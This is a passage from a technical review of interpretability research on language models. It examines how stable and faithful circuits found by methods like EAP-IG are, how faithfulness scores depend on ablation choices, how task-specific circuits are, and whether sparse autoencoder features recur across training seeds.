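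The team then repeated circuit discovery on data resampled in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap samples by picking prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
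| IOI, Llama base | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama base | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama base | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The overall means cover different sets of tasks because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five rows with all three results, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the bootstrap results look even worse by comparison.

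The ICML 2026 version of the paper proposes 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Only one bootstrap result in the table passes it, the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small, and that circuit consists of a single edge. A stability test therefore also needs a threshold for how well the circuit reproduces the model. The team's noise experiment supports this too. When they corrupted prompts with random noise instead of different words, circuits became more consistent at high noise levels but reproduced the model poorly.

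### Why the bootstrap results are lower

A bootstrap sample of a large dataset omits about 37% of the prompts and repeats some of the others, so it contains fewer distinct prompts than a fresh dataset of the same size. Bootstrapping can be a harsher test than using fresh data when a few prompts have extreme scores, because one sample may omit such a prompt and another may count it three times.

The repeats probably do not explain the whole gap, because an average over many inputs varies about as much across bootstrap samples as it would across new samples of the same size. A difference between the datasets may matter more. The bootstrap samples came from a fixed dataset that an earlier paper had released, while a program generated new prompts for the fresh datasets.

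The circuit errors on IOI support this explanation. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For the instruct version of Llama, the error was 0.69 on the fixed dataset, 0.69 on the bootstrap samples, and 0.22 on fresh datasets. For the base version, the figures were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.15. EAP-IG evidently fit the fixed IOI dataset badly even before resampling, so resampling did not cause the problem.

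The other two tasks, greater-than and agreement, give a cleaner comparison because the errors were similar under both methods. In the instruct model, overlap on greater-than fell from 0.51 with fresh data to 0.33 under the bootstrap, and overlap on agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.69. The bootstrap still gave less stable circuits, but the gap was smaller than on IOI, where overlap fell from 0.76 to 0.34.

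More data should reduce sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tested this in vision transformers, which classify images. For each image class and each sample size from 8 to 128 images, it extracted 20 circuits and compared them. Their overlap rose steadily with the number of images.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the scoring formula, the way they combined scores across prompts (a sum or a median), and the ablation. In the table, "patching" uses activations from the corrupted prompt, "mean" uses an average activation, and "positional mean" uses a separate average for each position in the prompt. "Clean-corrupted" is a simplified scoring method that uses only the two end points. For each task, the table compares the instruct model's circuits with the most central of the seven.

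| Scoring, combination, ablation | Greater-than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 0.417 (23 edges) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, patching | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, patching | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, positional mean | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) |
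| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, patching | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) |

These overlaps look alarming partly because the circuits are tiny. The selection procedure started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and stopped as soon as some of them formed a path from input to output, whether or not the circuit worked well. The lowest overlap, 0.071, is between circuits of six and nine edges that share one of their 14 distinct edges. Two more shared edges would have raised it to 0.25.

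The Jaccard index can also be low when one circuit is mostly a smaller version of another. In the agreement column, the bottom circuit shares 15 of its 16 edges with the central circuit, but their index is only 0.577. A more extreme case is the base model on IOI, where one setting produced a 448-edge circuit that contained all seven edges of the central circuit, but the index was 0.016.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits across three seeds in models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. The median Jaccard index for IOI circuits was 0.53, but a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 0.68 and 89%. Researchers who report both measures can tell whether two analyses found different edges or stopped at different sizes.

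Poor fit is a more serious problem for the settings table. The IOI circuits had errors of 0.69 to 0.82, and the agreement circuits had errors of 0.73 to 0.76. These errors hardly depended on which edges were in the circuit. On IOI, all five circuits that used patching had an error of 0.69, whether they had 3 edges or 12, and the error changed only when the ablation changed. This suggests that the error mostly reflected the ablated remainder of the model and that the selected edges contributed very little. If so, different settings could easily pick different edges, because no particular set was needed.

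The Greater-than task gives better evidence of real sensitivity. Six of its seven circuits had errors of about 0.20, meaning they agreed with the model on about four prompts in five, yet their overlap with the central circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571 (excluding the central circuit itself). The circuits for GPT-2 small on IOI matched the model more closely, with errors of 0.10 to 0.14. Switching from a sum to a median, or from patching to mean ablation, did not change the 20 edges selected. Changing the scoring formula had a much larger effect. Overlap with those 20 edges was 0.391 for EAP and 0.042 for EAP-IG on activations. But the EAP-IG circuit had only five edges and an error no higher than those of the others, so the edges may barely affect the error here too.

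The experiment therefore shows that circuit discovery can return very different lists of edges under settings like those in published work. It is much weaker evidence that well-fitting circuits are unstable, because few of its circuits fit well.

### Larger grids of settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* covered a wider range of circuit sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000, on IOI in GPT-2 small. It combined six scoring objectives with different ablations, corrupted prompts, metrics, size rules, prompt variants and samples of prompts, giving 15,840 configurations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.14, and the median pair shared 4% of its edges. For circuits of the median size, 200 edges, an index of 0.14 is about 45 times what random selection would give.

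Differences in circuit size also account for some of this disagreement. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. The paper therefore also compared a much coarser property, whether each circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Pairs of circuits with the same number of edges still differed on this 27% of the time. Changing the settings can therefore alter a claim that a researcher might reasonably publish, as well as the exact list of edges.

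The choice of metric had the largest influence on such conclusions. When the paper summarised each circuit by its main layers and its size class, two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time. Fixing the metric reduced this to 59%. Fixing the sample of prompts reduced it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the analyst's choices matter far more than the sample of prompts, at least for these broad summaries.

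One response is to run many settings and keep the edges on which they agree. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this with 25 settings. Only 625 edges (2.5%) appeared in every run, and 73% appeared in fewer than half. Edges found in every run had about 70 times the average influence of those found only once. However, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the measured effect of ablating it was only 0.29, so agreement between settings is a weak guide to causal importance.

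Results from Makou and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement between circuits is harmless. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and varied how rare the words were. The circuits differed both between rarity levels and between repeated runs at the same level. But in the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the rarity levels were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so much of the variation was in edges that the behaviour did not need.

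### Different templates and different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested whether better scoring reduces the variation that Méloux and colleagues reported. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and analysed each sentence template separately.

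CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. CEAP reproduced the model's behavior with smaller circuits than EAP-IG for nearly all the agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. The evidence supports using CEAP for stability, with no apparent loss in how well the circuits reproduce the model.

Differences between templates persisted with better scoring. Wu, Tonin and Cevher scored 1,000 agreement prompts individually in GPT-2 small and found a separate circuit for each. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Templates also affected the circuits in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

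These differences can matter when researchers try to control a model. A circuit that encouraged plural verbs after "The senators like to watch television shows and" pushed the model towards singular verbs when the team applied it to a prompt of the form "The teachers the parents". The circuits for the two prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.13.

This seems to conflict with the mean of 0.799 for paraphrases, which was the highest of the three resampling results. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe the earlier paper as finding dramatically different circuits for paraphrases, but that average does not support such a strong description. There are several ways in which both sets of results could be right:

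- **Averaging.** Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each whole dataset. If two datasets contain similar mixtures of sentence types, their averages can agree even when each sentence type uses a different circuit.
- **The size of the change.** Many of the agreement templates are not paraphrases of each other. In the "senators" prompt the verb must agree with the first noun, while in "The teachers the parents" it must agree with the second. A model could reasonably need different connections for these.
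- **The task.** The clearest split between templates was on subject-verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.
- **Circuit size.** The earlier circuits often had a few dozen edges or fewer. Their strongest edges could be common to several templates while weaker edges differ.

The separation is also less complete in some models. In small models trained on Python code, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits for different templates, with about 5% of the edges, had average overlaps of 0.21 to 0.45. Random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03. Some of these models had mostly zero weights, which other researchers had hoped would produce simpler circuits, but these sparse models did not clearly use one circuit for all templates.

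Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can take countless forms. Their evidence is still consistent with a circuit that has a shared core plus parts that depend on the template. It also shows that a circuit averaged over several templates may describe none of them well, so researchers should check each template before combining them.

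### Extreme scores on single prompts

Circuits can also appear to work well on average but fail badly on particular prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace much of this to the way the score is calculated. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts. A perfect circuit scores 0. If the full model changes by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.40, the score is 0.2. If the model changes by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.06, the score is 5, even though the gap between them is only half as large.

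One agreement prompt scored 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 with a larger circuit. The highest scores generally came from prompts on which the full model barely responded to the corruption. The absolute gap between circuit and model instead tended to be larger on prompts with a strong response. The team recommends adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, so that weak responses don't dominate.

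The division is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak response, the edge scores were also spread more evenly over the network, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of the total. The circuit misses relatively more on those prompts, but the difference is smaller than the score indicates.

### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee stability instead of measuring it afterwards. Their method can be added to any discovery program that ignores the order of its examples:

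1. Make many random subsamples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery program on each subsample.
3. Count how often each edge or neuron enters the circuit.
4. Certify it as "in" or "out" if one of the two decisions wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, after allowing for sampling error, and abstain otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the parts certified as "in". The decisions come with a radius $r$, the number of examples that someone could add, delete or replace without reversing them:

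$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula depends on how many subsamples an edit can affect. With $r$ edits, a subsample leaves out all the edited examples with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change an edge's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, one edit can lower the share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the radius is 1.

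However, a majority is not enough for certification. If an edge's share fell to 0.55, it would no longer meet the 0.95 threshold, and the method would abstain and drop the edge from the circuit. According to the paper's theorem, certified decisions stay the same, but the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. An edit within the radius could therefore change a decision from "in" to "abstain", though not to "out".

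Anani and colleagues tested the method on the image classifiers ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and on GPT-2 small, using 1,000 subsamples and a confidence level of 99.9%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the neurons, while the standard circuits reached 83% with 70%. The gains in ViT-B/16 were small. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit answered every prompt correctly when the test prompts were of the same type as those used for discovery, but the certified circuits used 12.9% of the edges for IOI instead of 30%, and 1% for greater-than instead of 4%. On a harder version of IOI with added distracting clauses, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy and the standard one 85%, at about the same size. The team reported the best of nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ for each language test, which favours the certified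 circuits somewhat.

The radii for GPT-2 small range from 8 to 59 edits on datasets of 100 prompts, but they depend on deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts. Each vote is then based on an average of five prompts or one, respectively, and at 99% more than a third of subsamples would contain no prompts. An edit rarely affects a vote based on so little data, so a large radius follows largely from the method's design and does not show that a circuit found on all 100 prompts would survive 59 edits.

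The practical benefit may come mainly from leaving out edges on which the subsamples disagree. In the image models, certified circuits were more accurate than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold helped beyond the effect of averaging. The guarantee covers only changes in the dataset, not changes in the metric, ablation or scoring formula.

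## How circuits are graded and why the grade depends on the test

A circuit that stays the same across datasets is of little use unless it also reproduces the model's behaviour. Researchers usually check this with a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the paper that introduced EAP-IG, defines a task's circuit as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model's. Under that definition, changing the test can change which circuit is correct.

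### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria along with the IOI circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when the components in $X$ work normally and the rest are ablated.

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
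- Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter under some condition. There should be a subset $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant routes. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 4. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the model's stays at 4.

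Nobody can check completeness in full, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads and a greedy search for the worst case, and only the greedy search found the large gaps mentioned earlier. They also graded a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful by this measure, but random knockouts showed that it was much less complete.

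Later papers use the same words for different quantities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness as how much performance remains when the circuit is ablated, so the ideal value is 0. Makou and colleagues define minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

### A percentage that can exceed 100

Researchers often report faithfulness as the logit difference recovered:

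$$\text{recovered} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3, the circuit recovers 75%. If the circuit has 5, it recovers 125%. A score above 100% means that the right answer's lead over the wrong answer is larger in the circuit than in the full model, so it isn't necessarily an excellent result. This can happen when the ablation removes components that reduce that lead.

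The score also depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5/3.5, or 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 67% and 300%, which average to 183%.

### Six choices behind one score

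Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that define an ablation test.

| Choice | Options | The original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the network | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, SAE features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components (nodes), edges, or full paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt (resampling), noise | Mean |
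| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven well-known studies, including the IOI, greater-than and ACDC papers, and found that each used a different combination. They then retested the published IOI circuit, which originally scored 87%.

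Testing edges instead of nodes raised the score considerably. With edges and specific token positions, the median was well over 100%. The team's similarly titled blog post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, gives an average close to 150%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, but their node test left every connection between the selected heads intact, including connections the circuit omits. The 87% was therefore measured on a larger circuit than the published one, and the edge test is closer to their hypothesis.

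Replacing means with resampled activations lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered it. Averaging over more prompts raised the score, and the blog post reports reproducing the published 87% with only about four. The team suspected that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many removes the information.

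Scores also varied widely around the average. For node ablation, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were systematically higher when the indirect object was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits diverged most from the full model. The circuits for IOI and for completing Python docstrings failed even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

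### The ablation helps to define the task

Some of these differences arise because the tests require the circuit to do different things. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activation with its mean over prompts containing three unrelated names, and this mean still carried the information that a name should come next. A circuit tested this way only has to select the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also determine that the answer is a name.

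Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so the correct mechanism was not in doubt. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, which has no effect, so the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge.

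An earlier study tested three resampling-based discovery programs against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling circuit and had each one score edges, all three recovered it perfectly. This is a problem for any study that checks a discovery program against a published circuit without matching the ablation.

A replacement value can also push a model towards a wrong answer. In Pythia-2.8B, a published circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling copies in activations from an athlete who plays a different sport, which reduces the circuit's accuracy to zero. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact.

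### Which choices have become standard

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared benchmark that settles several of these choices. It supplies a fixed corrupted prompt for every clean one, ablates everything outside the circuit with activations from that prompt, and measures the logit difference. It also sets the zero point at the fully ablated model, $\varnothing$:

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

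If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model −4, then $f$ is 7/8, or 87.5%. The older formula gives the same circuit 75%.

The benchmark allows circuits built from different units and measures the size of each in edges, counting a whole component as all its outgoing edges. It tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots $f$ against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. If $f$ were 1.25 at every size, CPR would be 1.25, which counts as better than a perfect match, while CMD would be 0.25, which counts as an error.

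Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that CPR rewards overshooting, and that both CPR and CMD give circuits with 1–2% of the model no more weight than circuits with 50–51%, where nearly any ranking has recovered the behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD gives a worse score to methods that correctly find components with negative effects, because such methods include those components early.

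Outside the benchmark, grading methods still vary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses mean ablation and scores a circuit by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit. The test leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so a high score shows only that the selected neurons are enough without the other neurons in later layers.

Resampling lowered the scores of the circuits that Miller and colleagues examined, but it can also be the easier test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with resampling than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and much less complete. Makou and colleagues used resampling to find circuits with ACDC, and these circuits kept most of the model's accuracy when tested with resampling. Their accuracy was between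 14% and 68% under mean ablation and, in the larger models, near chance under zero ablation. The clean and corrupted prompts differed at only five tokens, so resampling left everything before those tokens intact.

Testing nodes instead of edges can also raise or lower a circuit's score. Makou and colleagues compared a strict edge test with one that keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For IOI, the strict edge test gave the higher score, but only because the circuit scored above the full model.

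### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

A faithful circuit could still consist mostly of parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also tested circuits for consistency (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specificity (a task's circuit matters more for that task than other circuits do).

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The five models had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The procedure had three steps:

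1. For each of 1,000 examples per task, score every component with EAP-IG and keep the top 10% as that example's circuit.
2. Form the task circuit from the components that appear in at least half of the example circuits.
3. Zero-ablate the task circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

They repeated this with RelP as the scoring method, and with individual MLP neurons as the units instead of attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

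Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Necessity compares the accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and makeup, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits, in percentage points. The table gives the median for reuse and the mean for the other two.

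| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur across examples but are not specific to one task. Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Under RelP, the overall gap between the two was 5.4 points, but it came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

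Neuron circuits show the reverse. The neurons that recur make up only about 4% of an example's circuit, but removing them hurts performance on their own task much more than on other tasks. IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The pattern also held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, with specificity gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. They did not test multi-step tasks or models above 4 billion parameters, where the trade-off could be different.

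### Two methods, two circuits

For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the discovery method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped even less, at 0.16.

An overlap of 0.23 is still well above the roughly 0.05 expected if each method had picked a tenth of the model at random, and the methods' scores for individual components were weakly correlated, at 0.36. But the methods tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, while the RelP circuits had slightly more attention heads than MLP blocks on average. A researcher might conclude from EAP-IG, but probably not from RelP, that Gemma solves these tasks almost entirely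 in its MLP blocks.

### The part played by MLP blocks

The size of the circuits explains much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a 10% circuit contains 24 components. EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of them, whatever the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, so high reuse within a task and high overlap between tasks are almost unavoidable.

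This also weakens the necessity result. The random control should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the EAP-IG circuits for addition include all 28 MLP blocks, so none are left for the control. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect general damage from losing MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani looked more closely at the 17 components that appear in all six of Llama-3.2-3B's task circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens in every task. This fits the idea that the shared components do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form, but the study did not examine what the MLP blocks compute.

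The components left after removing the shared parts are not cleanly task-specific either. The team split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components found in only one of them, then ablated each set separately. Ablating the components unique to one task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when the team ablated its unique components, while the other tasks lost 25%.

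Specificity can be low even if the six tasks don't all use the same computation. Two tasks could rely on different features within the same MLP block, and ablating the whole block would damage both. Sharing is not necessarily a defect, since a model that reuses general operations may handle new tasks better. But the results are evidence against treating a component circuit as a module that someone can remove or edit without side effects.

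### Whether SAE features avoid the trade-off

An SAE feature is narrower than an MLP block and should correspond to something more meaningful than a single neuron, but Li and Subramani found that feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits. They tested this in Gemma-2-2B with a set of published SAEs, one for each of the model's 26 layers.

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
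|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement in reuse over neurons comes from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Feature circuits were also smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, for similar necessity and specificity. SAEs with about four times as many features did not increase reuse on the three tasks the team checked.

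The IOI results may explain why reuse is so low. Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from example to example. If so, low reuse partly reflects how the model works, because prompts about Mary and Frodo involve different names. A useful account would have to describe what the different features have in common, which a list of recurring features cannot do.

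This evidence is preliminary. It covers one model, and the SAEs missed some of the variance in its activations on these prompts, ranging from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. The team held this missing part at its normal value throughout, so the test did not cover any task information it contained.

### What a published score supports

A high faithfulness score supports only the claim that the selected parts of a network are enough to reproduce the measured behaviour, on average, over a particular set of prompts and with a particular replacement for the rest of the network. It does not show that the model depends on those parts. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, a comparison set of heads in Llama-3B preserved more accuracy than the proposed circuit on several languages when everything else was set to zero. But removing the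 comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study attributes such results to redundancy or to the removal of other heads that were interfering.

The score also does not test whether the explanation of each part is correct. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces an activation with one from any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a component supposedly detects even numbers, swapping in its activation from a different even number should leave the output unchanged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits that score well under mean ablation, but acknowledges that they are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing.

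To make a faithfulness score interpretable, a paper needs to report several things beside it:

- All six choices in the ablation test, the corrupted prompts, and whether the average comes before or after the division.
- The scores of the fully ablated model and of random circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and the discovered circuit won every time.
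- The spread across prompts, including the worst cases.
- The result under another ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports its effects under removal and under patching in two directions.
- The damage from removing the circuit, both to its own task and to unrelated ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine these into a single number by capping the damage to the target task at the effect of patching all candidate components, then subtracting the average damage to other tasks.
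- The overlap with a circuit from a second discovery method, along with the sizes of both circuits.

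## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Attention heads and neurons are fixed parts of a model, so two teams studying GPT-2 small can refer to the same ones. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, however, are learned in a training run that starts from random weights, and a second run may produce different features. If it does, a circuit built from features, or a safety check that monitors one of them, depends partly on the random weights used in the first run.

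### How an SAE works

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at a single token, and processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature, $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The numbers that remain, $f$, are the strengths of the active features.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$.

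Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector determines when it is active, and its decoder vector is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both, over millions or billions of activations, to reduce the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The language model does not change.

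Three sparsity rules are common. The last column of the table shows each one applied to four features with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1.

| Rule | Strength of feature $i$ | Penalty $S(f)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z_i)$ | Sum of the strengths (L1) | 5, 2, 1, 0 |
| TopK, with $k = 2$ | $z_i$ if it is among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | None | 5, 2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | $z_i$ if it exceeds the feature's own learned threshold, otherwise 0 | Number of active features | 5, 0, 1, 0 |

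Each sparsity rule has a drawback, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The ReLU penalty also shrinks the features that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. It requires decoder directions of fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstruction. TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, regardless of how many are needed to reconstruct it. BatchTopK instead limits the average number over a batch. JumpReLU has no setting for the number of active features, so researchers have to reach a target by trial and error.

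The seed determines the starting weights. The loss has many local minima, and training from a different start can end in a different one.

### Matching two lists of features

Reordering an SAE's features leaves its output unchanged, so feature 12 in one SAE has no reason to correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

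Suppose SAEs A and B have two features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose one autoencoder has features A1 and A2, and another has B1 and B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both count as found again at a similarity threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because this gives a total similarity of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the reverse pairing. A2 then falls below the threshold, so only A1 counts as found again.

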